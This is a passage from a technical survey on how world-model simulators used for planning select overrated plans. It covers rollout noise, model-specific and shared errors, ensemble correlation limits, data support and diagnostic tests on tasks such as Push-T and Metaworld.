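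The mistake did not produce an unusual validation loss, the average error on examples held out from training. If the held-out examples have the same wrong labels, a model that reproduces the mistake will do well on them. Lowering this loss also does not necessarily make planning safer. On TwoRoom, another navigation task, Tian and colleagues recalculated some of LeWM's internal statistics, which lowered the validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012, but the share of solved problems that CEM later lost rose from 7% to 10%.

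The label mistake explains the results for one simulator on one task. On Cube, the failing plans mostly used actions of normal size, and Tian and colleagues do not trace those errors to a specific fault in the data. Results on Wall also vary between versions of the same simulator. Zhang and Li used a DINO-WM that the developers of JEPA-WM had trained, and a single plan from a search of the same size succeeded in 64.6% of their episodes. This was much better than their smaller search, with 5 rounds of 64 samples, which succeeded in 16.0%. They tested only two search sizes, so their results cannot show whether success peaked at a size in between.

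Ordinary benchmarks can hide the decline. The released evaluation for Wall stops each search after 10 iterations, just before the peak, and lets the agent plan again from where it ends up. Under those rules, CEM with the uncorrected DINO-WM solved 88% of the problems by its second plan.

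## When averaging, ensembles and more data help

Averaging several predictions removes only the part of the error that differs between them. Suppose an agent averages k predictions of each plan's score. Across candidate plans, the error of each prediction has variance σ², and the errors of any two predictions correlate at ρ. The variance of their sum then consists of k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives

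variance of the average error = σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

As k grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks toward zero but the first stays the same, so the variance never falls below ρ times the variance of a single prediction. Arbuzov converts this into an effective number of independent predictions, k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ]. If twelve judges have biases that correlate at 0.9, averaging them removes bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. Their noise is independent, so averaging reduces it to 0.29 of one judge's, which makes the panel look much more reliable than it is.

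The meaning of ρ depends on what the agent averages. For repeated rollouts of one simulator, ρ is the share of the error variance that repeats on every run, including both model-specific and shared error. For separately trained simulators, each averaged over many rollouts, only the shared error counts toward ρ. If, for example, rollout noise contributes 0.5 to the error variance, model-specific error 0.2 and shared error 0.3, ten rollouts of one simulator reduce the total from 1 to 0.55, and further rollouts cannot reduce it below 0.5. One rollout in each of ten simulators reduces it to 0.37, and adding more simulators cannot reduce it below 0.3.

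The same floor limits how well an ensemble protects an agent from odd plans. In the earlier example with wide errors, one odd plan competed with 99 ordinary ones and won 22% of the time. The simulator's repeatable error on the odd plan had a standard deviation of 3. If the agent averages ten simulators whose errors on that plan are independent, the plan wins about 4% of the time. If the errors correlate at 0.5, it wins 16% of the time, and at 0.9 it wins 21%.

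Vision-language models, which some planners use to score imagined videos, tend to fail on the same questions. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared which questions 17 such models answered correctly. The average correlation was 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families. Together, the 17 models had the statistical power of fewer than three independent voters.

### How support limits extra computation

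Kim and colleagues tested extra rollouts, extra candidates and new data on the same five tasks, as part of a method they call CURE (Certify, Upweight, Rollout, Explore). In one task, a ball must reach a goal line while a gust pushes it sideways. Two others use a simulated robot arm, with and without a block to push. The last two come from Language-Table, in which a robot pushes a block across a table toward a target. One of these uses simulation and the other uses real video. The main simulator was a video model with 28 million parameters, small enough for them to repeat each result over 20 random seeds.

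Each training clip showed one action in one scene and its outcome. Most clips showed a default action, such as the usual kick under the usual wind, while the test scenes required other actions. These made up 25% of the clips at high support, 5% at partial support and 0.5% at low support. Kim and colleagues measured regret, the value lost by not taking the best available action, on a scale where the best action scores 0 and a random action scores 1 on average.

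They bound the regret of a planner π by

regret(π) ≤ ε ‖α_π* − α_π‖ + E[û(x, a*) − û_π(x)].

Here π* is the planner that always takes the best action a* in scene x, û is the simulator's predicted value of an action, and û_π is its predicted value for what π does. The weight α is the support ratio introduced earlier, a planner's probability of taking an action divided by the data collector's. The bars denote a root mean square over the training data. The error ε is also a root mean square, taken after subtracting each scene's average error over all actions, because an error that raises every action's predicted value equally cannot change which action is chosen.

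The bound follows from writing each true value as the predicted value plus an error. The predicted values give the second term. The errors give an average over the training data, weighted by α_π* − α_π, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this average is at most the product in the first term. If the planner always takes the action with the highest predicted value, the second term is never positive, so the bound holds with the first term alone.

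Suppose the best action makes up a share p of the clips in a scene, and the planner wrongly takes the default action, which makes up the rest. The weight difference is then √(1/p + 1/(1 − p)), which is 2.3 for a share of 25%, 4.6 for 5% and 14.2 for 0.5%. The same average error allows about six times as much regret when the share is 0.5% as when it is 25%. If no clip shows the best action, the bound is infinite.

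The agent doesn't know the best action, so it cannot calculate this bound. Kim and colleagues instead compare the planner with each fixed action b:

certificate for b = E[û_π(x) − û(x, b)] − ε̂ ‖α̂_b − α̂_π‖.

The hats mark estimates from the data. The first term is the simulator's predicted gain from using the planner instead of always taking b. The second is how far error and poor support could distort that comparison. A simulator passes if the certificate exceeds a small negative tolerance for every b. A similar calculation for a single scene shows whether to trust one decision.

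On simulated Language-Table, one version of the simulator was trained with more weight on rare actions and on those the planner tends to choose. Averaging 16 rollouts per action instead of using one reduced its regret from 0.17 to 0.12 at partial support, but left it above 0.68 at low support. Scoring 128 candidates instead of 16 reduced its regret from 0.39 to 0.18 at partial support, and the ordinary simulator's from 0.45 to 0.30. At low support, scoring more than 16 candidates did not help the ordinary simulator, whose regret was 0.75 with 16 and 0.77 with more.

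Reweighting also needed some relevant examples in the training data. At partial support, giving rare actions more weight reduced regret from 0.25 to 0.17, and adding weight on the planner's likely choices reduced it to 0.14. At low support, all three versions had a regret of 0.72 to 0.73. Elsewhere, reweighting did reduce low-support regret, by 0.23 in the ball task and by 0.13 on real Language-Table video.

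On simulated Language-Table, the 22% of decisions that passed the certificate had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Decisions were not better when the video was sharper or looked more accurate. When Kim and colleagues instead selected the 22% of decisions whose videos most closely matched the real ones pixel by pixel, regret was 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest. The ordinary simulator also produced more realistic videos of recorded actions than CURE's simulators, but its regret was 3.1 times as high.

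### Aiming new data at missing actions

At low support, Kim and colleagues added 300 clips, chosen in several ways, and retrained the simulator. Clips aimed at the missing actions reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.29. Clips from the usual behaviour reduced it to 0.38, about four fifths of that improvement. If those clips departed from the default action as rarely as before, only one or two of the 300 would have shown a missing action. This improvement is therefore larger than expected from coverage alone, and some of it may come from the new scenes in the clips or from the additional training.

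Choosing actions uniformly gave a regret of 0.31, because nearly every action other than the default needed more examples. Targeting matters more when only some cases are short of data. In a test that divided the clips among the three support levels, an even split needed 900 clips to reach a regret of 0.13, which CURE reached with 600.

*pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) shows how an average prediction error can hide this kind of gap. It uses 206 recorded demonstrations of Push-T, the block-pushing task. From every fourth recorded state, Pandya randomly altered the next eight actions and ran them in a physics simulator, which produced 6,013 short clips of things the demonstrators had not done. Pandya trained one version of a world model with these clips and one without, using the same number of training updates for each, and repeated the comparison in 15 training runs.

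| Measure | Demonstrations only | With altered actions |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out demonstrations | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Error in block position after random actions (pixels) | 14.8 | 7.1 |
| Correlation between predicted and true ranking of plans | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Regret of the chosen plan (roughly in pixels) | 7.56 | 2.77 |
| Overlap of block and target when planning | 43.8% | 78.4% |

Adding the extra clips made the planner far better but hardly changed the error on held-out demonstrations. Without them, planning did worse than the same network's policy acting directly, which reached an overlap of 72.1%. The clips increased both the variety and the volume of the data, so the comparison does not separate the two effects, but greater volume alone should also have improved predictions on the held-out demonstrations. Even with the clips, the model still overestimated the chosen plans,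 predicting an average of 10.9 pixels of progress toward the goal when the plans achieved 1.2.

*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) compared two world models trained on the same amount of data. Each learned from the same 200 expert demonstrations and from 1,000 episodes that a robot policy generated, including its failures. One model's episodes came from an earlier version of the policy with more varied behaviour, and that model predicted held-out episodes better. How often training uses each example also matters, because a dataset can contain rare cases that training seldom uses. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes further training that drew examples equally from every task instead of equally from every frame. This improved both main parts of the simulator without new data.

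### When more of the same data is enough

More data from the same source can reduce some errors that an ensemble cannot. Simulators trained on one dataset all learn its chance patterns, such as a run of unusually lucky grasps, so they share the resulting errors. A larger dataset makes these errors smaller. It also contains more examples of rare actions. If an action appears in 0.5% of clips, 1,000 clips contain about five examples and 100,000 contain about 500. If the data collector never takes an action, more data adds no examples of it, and the simulator can predict its effect only by generalizing from other actions.

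In *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026) analyse this limit with information theory. They measure how much better a simulator predicts the next state when it is given the action than when it averages over the actions a policy might take. They prove that this improvement cannot exceed the mutual information between action and next state, given the current state. This mutual information is zero in the case Xu and colleagues described, where every situation comes with only one action.

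Suppose a data collector chooses between two actions that always lead to different next states. If the rarer action makes up 25% of the data, the ceiling is 0.81 bits. At 5% it is 0.29 bits, and at 0.5% it is 0.045 bits. Training therefore does little to make a simulator distinguish the two actions when one is very rare. But the ceiling applies to an average over situations and actions, so a simulator can still learn a rare action from thousands of examples.

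Their experiments on Push-T fit this more limited reading. They tested how much of the robot's true position a video model reproduced after 33 steps, with actions chosen by a weak policy absent from its training data. The score was 0.267 after training on 3,000 expert episodes and only 0.275 after training on 300,000. Adding 500 episodes aimed at informative actions to the original 3,000 raised it to 0.485. But more expert data helped more than the targeted episodes when a different policy pushed the block away from the target. The score for the block's position was then 0.190 with 3,000 expert episodes, 0.201 with the 500 targeted episodes added, and 0.282 with 300,000 expert episodes. The larger expert dataset evidently contained some useful variation by accident.

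Variety alone does not guarantee an improvement either. Bateman and colleagues also tried random exploration and methods that reward a robot for reaching surprising states. On Push-T, 500 such episodes barely improved the simulator's response to actions, possibly because they were too far from the existing data to connect with it. In a small grid world called Four Rooms, random actions were the best source of data, but only if episodes could start anywhere.

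No amount of data helps when the simulator lacks a necessary input, such as the other players' orders in Diplomacy, or when every record contains the same mistake, such as the wrong position labels in the Wall task.

### Why separately trained simulators can agree and be wrong

An ensemble's members usually differ in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. As a result, they make different errors where the data is consistent with several answers, but they tend to make similar errors where their common design biases them all toward one answer.

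*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) describes how networks built from ReLU units, a common type that outputs either zero or a straight line, behave outside their training data. These networks are made up of linear pieces. Training places many short pieces where there is data, and the outermost pieces continue as straight lines beyond it. In an invented example, several networks learn y = x² from points between 0 and 4. Near 4, their last pieces have slopes between 7.4 and 7.8. At x = 10, where the true value is 100, they predict values between about 60 and 63. Their predictions differ by less than 3, but all are more than 37 too low.

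Ensemble members can also agree on a wrong answer for inputs much like the training data. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) trained ten networks to imitate a crash simulation of a car's bumper beam. Nine had nearly identical average errors of about 2.5% on five held-out crashes. On two of those crashes, the nine agreed to within a few millimetres but shared the same bias. At one point on the beam, the ensemble's average plus or minus two standard deviations contained the true value at only 5% of the time steps.

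Checking whether the predictions contradict each other doesn't solve this either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) counts contradictions that several models share as evidence of shared error, but a shared mistake that is internally consistent produces no contradictions.

### Tests of disagreement as a warning

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested ensemble disagreement in DINO-WM on Push-T. They trained three networks to predict image features from the same fixed image encoder, and converted the predictions into block positions to compare with a physics simulator. In the main tests, the ensemble predicted one step ahead from the last three real images. They changed the environment partway through 200 runs and compared each run with an otherwise identical one without the change.

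When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's position rose to 2.79 times its previous level, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which didn't affect the block's motion, raised disagreement to 1.13 times its previous level.

The networks made almost no use of the block's motion. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier images with copies of the latest one, which removed all visible motion, prediction errors changed by at most a few percent. A separate classifier could detect the slippery floor from the image features, so the features did contain some evidence of it. But in the training data, friction never changed and the block moved only while the robot pushed it, so the networks did not need to use its earlier motion. More networks trained on the same data would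 probably also make little use of it.

The slippery floor changed the world rather than the plan, so another test in the same study is more relevant to a planner comparing candidates. The ensemble ran on its own predictions for ten steps, with either familiar or unfamiliar sequences of actions. With unfamiliar actions, the final position error was 2.6 times as large, but disagreement was only 1.2 times as large. Disagreement therefore rose along with the error but greatly understated the increase.

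Disagreement between the networks tracked error more closely on familiar actions. Its rank correlation with the error in the block's position was 0.56 one step ahead, but fell to 0.22 by step 15 of an imagined run. These results come from three networks on one task, each trained for only about 5% as many steps as the released model. The released model also ignored the block's motion, so the short training does not explain that part of the result.

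*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) found a similar dependence on familiarity in Cheetah, a simulated running task, using five predictors that shared one image encoder. The rank correlation between the predictors' disagreement and their prediction error was 0.678 with actions like those of a trained policy, but 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, with random actions. However, disagreement remained informative for two other types of simulator on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases, with correlations of 0.776 and 0.417. Adding a measure of distance from the training data slightly lowered these two correlations, although it had helped with the original five predictors.

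Even when disagreement identifies the worst predictions, it can greatly understate how wrong they are. Singh (2026) examined a released simulator of a four-legged robot in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*. Over imagined runs of 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. Both grow with time, which alone would produce some correlation, but disagreement also ranked errors better than the step count did. However, the average error one step ahead was 8.3 times the ensemble's standard deviation. After 100 steps, only 4.6% of errors were within one standard deviation, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated normal distribution.

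The ensemble's design was part of the cause. Its five members shared 89% of their parameters, and the released code fed their average prediction back to all of them at every step, which kept their predictions from diverging. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within one standard deviation rose from 4.6% to 33%. In separate models that Singh trained, using fully independent members brought the spread closer to the error, but the two still didn't match.

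Disagreement can also fall while error grows, as Berger and colleagues found in Dreamer when imagined runs drifted back toward familiar states. An agent that only discards its least reliable candidates may still be able to use disagreement whose scale is wrong. An agent that subtracts disagreement from a score needs a weight for it, and no single weight is right if the amount by which disagreement understates error varies with the horizon or with how familiar the actions are.

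### Penalties for disagreement

Some planners subtract a penalty for ensemble disagreement from each plan's score. This helps when the plans with high disagreement are also the overestimated ones, but it can do harm when disagreement reflects something else. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested the penalty on a simulated robot that had to cross an arena with fixed and moving obstacles, which it detected only through range readings. The planner compared 50 action sequences at a time. As the penalty's weight rose from 0 to 5, the collision rate rose from 26% to 34%.

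Disagreement was highest where the robot's future readings were hard to predict, which had little to do with its distance from obstacles. According to Wang, the penalty pushed the robot out of unpredictable areas and sometimes into predictable ones beside obstacles. Wang limits the conclusion to settings where the robot sees only part of the situation and costs change abruptly, and reports that such penalties give more sensible results when everything is visible and outcomes vary smoothly.

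*Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026) tested penalties for ensemble disagreement on four simulated tasks, with 100 random seeds per setting. A moderate penalty raised the success rate on Reacher, in which an arm reaches for a target, by about 11% of its original value. Some penalties also helped on Push-T and Cube, but every penalty tested lowered success on TwoRoom. Changing the number of ensemble members made little difference on Reacher, which may be because shared error or the weight on the penalty mattered more than the precision of the disagreement estimate.

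Kim and colleagues compared CURE with other methods, including an ensemble penalty. The penalty used ten simulators and scored each action by a lower bound on its value, so disagreement among the simulators lowered an action's score. The table shows regret averaged over four tasks, excluding the arm task that has no block. At low support, the last three rows include 300 extra clips aimed at missing actions.

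| Method | Low support | Partial support | High support |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 0.693 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| One simulator, 16 rollouts per action | 0.646 | 0.240 | 0.115 |
| One simulator with targeted clips | 0.436 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| Ten simulators with a lower bound | 0.428 | 0.236 | 0.127 |
| CURE | 0.385 | 0.178 | 0.107 |

Of the alternatives tested, the ensemble came closest to CURE. It also did better than a penalty for the spread between rollouts of one simulator, which had regrets of 0.462, 0.276 and 0.146. The correlation floor would lead us to expect this, because different simulators can reveal model-specific error that repeated rollouts of one simulator cannot.

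But its advantage over a single simulator without any penalty was small. At partial support, regret fell from 0.257 to 0.236. At low support, regret fell from 0.693 to 0.428, but nearly all of that improvement came from the extra clips, since one simulator with the same clips had a regret of 0.436.

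## How to tell which kind of error is being selected

Extra rollouts, more simulators and new data each reduce a different part of the error, so developers need to know which part affects the agent's choices most before using any of them. They can separate the causes with four tests, but not from a single disappointing plan. Rerunning the winning plan in the simulator needs only computation, rescoring it in another simulator takes a second training run, and the other two tests require executing plans.

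### Rerunning the winner

The test that needs the least compute is to rerun the winning plan in the same simulator with fresh random draws and compare the new average with the winning score. The fresh rollouts played no part in the selection, so their average is an unbiased estimate of S₁(a), the simulator's average for the plan. In the earlier example with 100 plans and one rollout each, the winner scored 3.55. Fresh rollouts would average 1.77, the plan's true value, because random noise was that simulator's only error.

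By contrast, the odd plan that the simulator rated at 4 will average 4 again however often the agent reruns it, even though it is worth −1. Rerunning changes only the rollout noise, which is the difference between a single score and S₁(a). The model-specific and shared errors are both part of S₁(a), so rerunning doesn't remove them. A score that stays about the same on the rerun therefore had little rollout noise in it, but the plan may still be excellent or useless.

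The new average must exclude the old rollouts. If the winning score came from four rollouts and the agent averages them with four fresh ones, half of the luck from selection remains. The fall in score for a single winner is also too noisy to judge by. When Hu and Tang rescored the starting and current instructions of their self-improvement loops on 64 questions never used for selection, the reported gain was no longer biased on average, but single estimates were still off by about 6 percentage points. Averaging the fall in score over many decisions gives a much steadier figure.

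A simulator without randomness passes this test automatically. DINO-WM, for example, gives the same plan exactly the same score every time. A language model whose samples nearly always agree passes almost as easily.

### Rescoring with a separately trained simulator

The next test is to train a second simulator on the same data with different random starting weights, then use it to score the winning plan over enough rollouts to average out the noise. If the plan's high score came from an error specific to the first simulator, the second will usually give it a lower score. On average, the second score equals the plan's true value plus the error that both simulators share.

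A large fall in a plan's score in a second simulator is informative, but agreement between the two simulators is weak evidence that the plan is good. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of their simulators' error was independent in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* They took released latent models, continued training each one with three random seeds, and compared the versions' errors on the best tenth of the candidates in each situation. The errors of versions trained with the same recipe had correlations between 0.72 and 1. If two simulators' errors are normal, equally large on average and correlated at 0.9, then when the first overrates a plan by 1.0, the second will overrate it by about 0.9 on average. In one situation where a robot arm had to move a cube, all three versions chose failing plans, and two chose the same one.

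These correlations may be higher than usual because the versions began from the same released weights. Versions trained with different recipes shared somewhat less error. A second simulator with a different design or different data is a harder test, but a fall would show only that the error depends on something the two simulators do not share.

### Comparing more candidates

Developers can also draw pools of, say, 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 candidates from the same proposal distribution, execute the highest-scoring candidate from each, and plot these winners' average predicted score and average executed value against pool size. With normal rollout noise, both curves rise and the gap between them widens. If the simulator overrates a rare kind of plan, the executed value rises and then falls.

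The shape alone does not identify the kind of error, since very heavy-tailed noise can also make the executed value fall. A third curve, the winner's average over fresh rollouts, helps distinguish the two kinds. This curve matches the executed value if rollout noise is the only error, whatever the noise's distribution, but stays well above it if the errors repeat. In the earlier example with one odd plan in a hundred, a pool of 100 gives 3.45 for both the predicted score and the fresh average, but an executed value of 0.29.

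The comparison isolates the effect of the number of candidates only if every pool comes from the same source. A longer CEM search also changes where the candidates lie, so the number of Wall problems that were solved and then lost reflects both effects. To change only the number of candidates, Jia and colleagues drew random subsets from candidates they had already executed. On Push-T, where CEM had generated the candidates, the simulator's choice from all 900 succeeded on 69% of tasks, close to the 73% on which at least one candidate succeeded. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the candidates were 30 stretches of recorded demonstrations. At least one succeeded on 95% of tasks, but DINO-WM's choice succeeded on only 50%, compared with 45% for a random pick. On the third of tasks where DINO-WM ranked the candidates worst, going from one candidate to 30 lowered success from 42%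 to 32%.

The Metaworld figures also show how a small overestimate can mislead. As the number of candidates rose from one to 30, the chosen plan's predicted cost fell from 0.80 to 0.53. Its real-outcome cost, which is the same distance measured from the image the plan actually led to, fell from 0.65 to 0.51. The two costs ended almost equal, yet the best candidate in the pool had a real-outcome cost about 0.30 lower than the chosen one. DINO-WM's predicted costs for these recorded plans were too high on average, and selecting for errors in a plan's favor roughly cancelled that bias. A plot of predicted score against executed value would have made the simulator appear to be choosing well.

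### Executing other candidates

Developers who execute only the winning plans can't see how the rejected ones would have done. If the environment can be reset to the same starting state, as a physics engine can, they can also execute a sample of the losing plans. They can then check whether the pool contained a good plan, and whether the top-scoring plan did better than a random one.

Zhang and Li did this with JEPA-WM, for every candidate in the last round of CEM. The small search had 5 rounds of 64 samples, and the large one had 30 rounds of 300.

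| Task and search | Some candidate succeeds | Top-scoring candidate succeeds | Random candidate succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, small | 90.3% | 56.2% | 34.0% |
| PointMaze, large | 91.7% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| Push-T, small | 26.4% | 18.1% | 1.8% |
| Push-T, large | 68.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

With the small search, most failures on Push-T occurred because no candidate in the last round would have worked. On PointMaze, a working plan was usually present but often didn't get the top score. After the large search, the top-scoring candidate did no better than a random one, but the scores were still useful because they had already guided the search to a region where most candidates succeed.

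If one candidate plan in a hundred is unusual, a random sample of 20 contains an unusual plan only 18% of the time, so developers should add some on purpose. They should also choose some plans without looking at the scores, since only those plans can be used to estimate the simulator's average error without selection bias.

A low prediction error on held-out data cannot replace these tests, because much of that error is often common to all candidates and hardly affects which one is chosen. In two of the cases Lu and colleagues studied, further training lowered the squared prediction error by 23%. It closed 57% of the gap between the simulator's choices and choices based on real outcomes in one case but only 8% in the other. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) found that correcting the errors that differ between candidates could improve their ranking more than correcting the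 error they share, even when it left a larger total error. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), a reproduction of LeWM on the TwoRoom task, the two most accurate of three versions performed worse than random actions when the goal was far away.

Signals that can be computed without executing a plan are also less conclusive. Novelty scores failed to identify the bad plans on Wall. The certificate from Kim and colleagues shows whether to trust a decision, but it doesn't show which part of the error could make that decision wrong.

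### The pattern for each cause

The table shows what to expect when one cause dominates, assuming normal noise and enough rollouts in the second simulator.

| Cause | Winner's score on fresh rollouts | Winner's score in a second simulator | As N grows | Other candidates when executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout noise | Falls to about the executed value | Falls to about the executed value | Score and value both rise, and the gap widens | Some beat the winner, with no pattern by kind of plan |
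| Model-specific error | Stays high | Falls toward the executed value | Value rises slowly, or falls if errors are much larger on odd plans | Plans that one simulator overrates are often not the ones another overrates |
| Shared error on odd plans | Stays high | Stays high | Score rises, value peaks and falls | Ordinary plans beat odd ones with higher scores |
| No good plan proposed | Stays near the low executed value | Stays near the low executed value | Both stay low | None succeeds |

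The error usually has more than one cause, and each drop in the selected plan's estimated score measures one of them. The drop when the same simulator scores the plan on fresh rollouts measures rollout noise. The further drop to the average score from other simulators measures the error specific to the original model. The remaining gap between that average and the plan's value when executed measures the error the simulators share.

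### Scoring a known solution

Executing every candidate takes a lot of work, and it may only show that all of them fail. Jia and colleagues found an easier way to separate bad proposals from bad scores. They built tasks from 30-step stretches of demonstrations and used the final image of each stretch as the goal, so the recorded actions were a known solution. When CEM failed, they had the simulator score that solution too. If its predicted cost was lower than every candidate's, they called the case a search failure, because CEM would have chosen the recorded actions if it had sampled them. Otherwise, they called it a scoring failure.

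On 64 Push-T tasks with DINO-WM, CEM failed 20 times. In 17 of these failures, the known solution had a lower predicted cost than all 900 recorded candidates, so they were search failures. The other three were scoring failures by this test. Jia and colleagues also executed the 900 candidates, and those three were the only failed tasks in which any candidate worked. On 96 other episodes, they compared the solution with all 9,000 candidates of each search, and 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures and 23 of JEPA-WM's 28 were search failures.

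The result on Metaworld was the opposite. In 67 failures with DINO-WM and 85 with JEPA-WM, the known solution never had the lowest predicted cost. To find out why, Jia and colleagues executed several plans per task with DINO-WM and measured how well the predicted cost and the real-outcome cost each separated successes from failures. The AUROC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, was 0.94 for real outcomes and 0.54 for predictions, so the distance to the goal image was a good measure and the problem was in the predictions. Within single tasks, the real-outcome cost ranked the successful plan above the failing one in 98% of pairs, compared with 25% for the predicted cost. The 25% is worse than chance because the pairs include CEM's choices, which the search had selected for low predicted cost.

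Their explanation uses the bound on the planner's loss mentioned earlier, which takes only a few steps to derive. Let rᵢ be the real-outcome cost of candidate i, and let its predicted cost be cᵢ = rᵢ + εᵢ. The planner takes candidate j, which has the lowest predicted cost, while candidate b is really the best. Since cⱼ ≤ c_b,

rⱼ − r_b ≤ ε_b − εⱼ ≤ max ε − min ε.

If the errors have mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the largest of N errors averages at most σ√(2 log N), and the smallest averages at least −σ√(2 log N). The planner's expected loss is therefore at most

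2σ√(2 log N).

For 9,000 candidates this is about 8.5σ, and for 36,000 about 9.2σ. The size of σ therefore matters much more than the number of candidates. If σ is small compared with the differences between good and bad plans, the planner chooses nearly the best candidate it has, so if it fails, none of the candidates was good. A large σ causes scoring failures instead.

The bound's assumptions do not hold in practice. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not centred on zero and depend on the action, and that CEM chooses its later candidates by their predicted costs. They use the bound to generate predictions to test rather than as a guarantee.

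### Larger searches and degraded simulators

One prediction was that a larger search would lower the real-outcome cost mainly where the search was at fault. Jia and colleagues gave CEM four times as many samples and measured how the predicted and real-outcome costs of its best-scoring candidate changed on each task. The rank correlation between the two changes was 0.51 for DINO-WM and 0.24 for JEPA-WM on Push-T, and −0.10 and −0.02 on Metaworld. The difference between Push-T and Metaworld was statistically clear only for DINO-WM. On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks with each simulator, but it lowered the real-outcome cost on only 48 tasks with DINO-WM and 53 with JEPA-WM.

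The label on an individual failure did not predict well whether more search would fix it. On the 96 Push-T episodes, pooled over both simulators, the larger search solved 16 of the 52 search failures and 3 of the 10 scoring failures, about the same share of each. A search failure shows that the simulator would have accepted a particular solution, but a somewhat larger search may still not find one.

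Searching less did not remove the scoring failures either. When Jia and colleagues cut CEM from 300 samples per round to 30 on 28 Metaworld development tasks, all the remaining failures were scoring failures, so even 450 candidates included plans that the simulator rated at least as highly as the known solution.

Another test kept Push-T and its planner fixed and degraded only the simulator, by rounding its predictor's weights to fewer bits. The table shows the share of CEM's failures on 32 development tasks that were scoring failures.

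| Precision | DINO-WM | JEPA-WM |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 22% | 33% |
| 6 bits | 80% | 0% |
| 5 bits | 90% | 38% |
| 4 bits | 91% | 73% |
| 3 bits | 100% | 100% |

The kind of failure therefore depends on the simulator as well as the task, and it can also depend on how far away the goal is. When Jia and colleagues moved the Push-T goal from 30 to 60 steps away, DINO-WM's scoring failures rose from 3 of 20 to 13 of 25, but 18 of JEPA-WM's 19 failures were still search failures.

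### What a scoring failure leaves open

A scoring failure does not show whether the error was random or systematic. If the known solution has a real cost of 0 and every candidate has a real cost of at least Δ, a scoring failure means that the error on the solution exceeds the error on some candidate by at least Δ. This follows from the definitions and holds for both kinds of error.

Rollout noise can't be the cause here, because these simulators give the same cost on every run. But model-specific error and shared error would produce the same label. The rounding test is probably an example of model-specific error, since rounding errors depend on one simulator's weights, and another simulator trained on the same data would have different weights.

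In Jia and colleagues' Metaworld measurements, the errors were not centred on zero. DINO-WM's predicted cost was typically 0.58 too high for the known solution and 0.23 too high for the most closely matching recorded plan, neither of which was chosen using the simulator. For CEM's best-scoring candidate, it was 0.29 too low. Part of this pattern comes from the scoring rule. The cost is a squared distance and cannot be negative, so any prediction error on a perfect plan makes that plan look worse. The figure for CEM's candidate includes the effect of selection, so it does not show that DINO-WM overrates such plans in general.

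To distinguish the two kinds of error, developers would have to execute both unusual and ordinary plans, chosen without regard to their scores, and compare the average signed error of the two groups. The simulator would have a systematic bias if it clearly overestimated the unusual plans on average. If their average error were near zero but the errors varied widely, the simulator would be misjudging plans in both directions, and the selected plans would be the ones it happened to overrate.

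They would also need to score the same plans in several simulators trained separately on the same data. For each plan, the average error estimates the shared error, and the spread of the errors estimates the model-specific error. The average for a winning plan should exclude the simulator used to select it, because selection favours that simulator's upward errors. Suppose that simulator overrated the winning plan by 0.5. If four others overrate it by 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, the error is mostly shared. If their errors are 0.1, −0.2, 0.0 and 0.1, the error is mostly specific to the simulator used for selection.

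## What to do about each kind of error

Averaging over more rollouts reduces rollout noise. When an agent can't run enough rollouts, shrinkage corrects its forecast for the remaining noise. Averaging over separately trained simulators reduces model-specific error, but the errors they share remain. Odd plans that all of these simulators overrate are therefore harder to correct. The remedies for them either use the existing training data in a new way or add new facts about what odd plans do. Whichever remedy the agent uses, it then picks the plan with the best corrected score, so selection starts to favour plans on which the correction fails.

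### Keeping plans close to the data

The bluntest limit is to forbid actions outside the range of the training data. This helped on the Wall task, but Tian and colleagues found that it lowered CEM's success on two others, from 0.64 to 0.61 on Cube and from 0.77 to 0.70 on TwoRoom. On TwoRoom, the share of solved problems that the planner later lost fell from 7% to 1%, so the limit nearly eliminated the failures it was meant to prevent. But these figures imply that the share of all problems that CEM solved at any iteration fell from about 83% to about 71%, evidently because the limit excluded plans that worked.

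A novelty penalty is softer, because a strange plan can still win if its predicted outcome is good enough. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, added one to DINO-WM. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, on the images used to train the simulator. Such a network rebuilds familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its rebuilding error can serve as a novelty score. CEM then minimizes

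penalized cost = distance to goal + w × (sum of novelty scores over the predicted states).

They tested this with deliberately small training sets on three simulated tasks, in which a robot arm pushes small particles, pushes a rope, or moves a cloth. The table shows how far the final arrangement was from the goal, averaged over five scenes per task (lower is better).

| Task | w = 0 | w = 0.125 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.375 | w = 0.5 |
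|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

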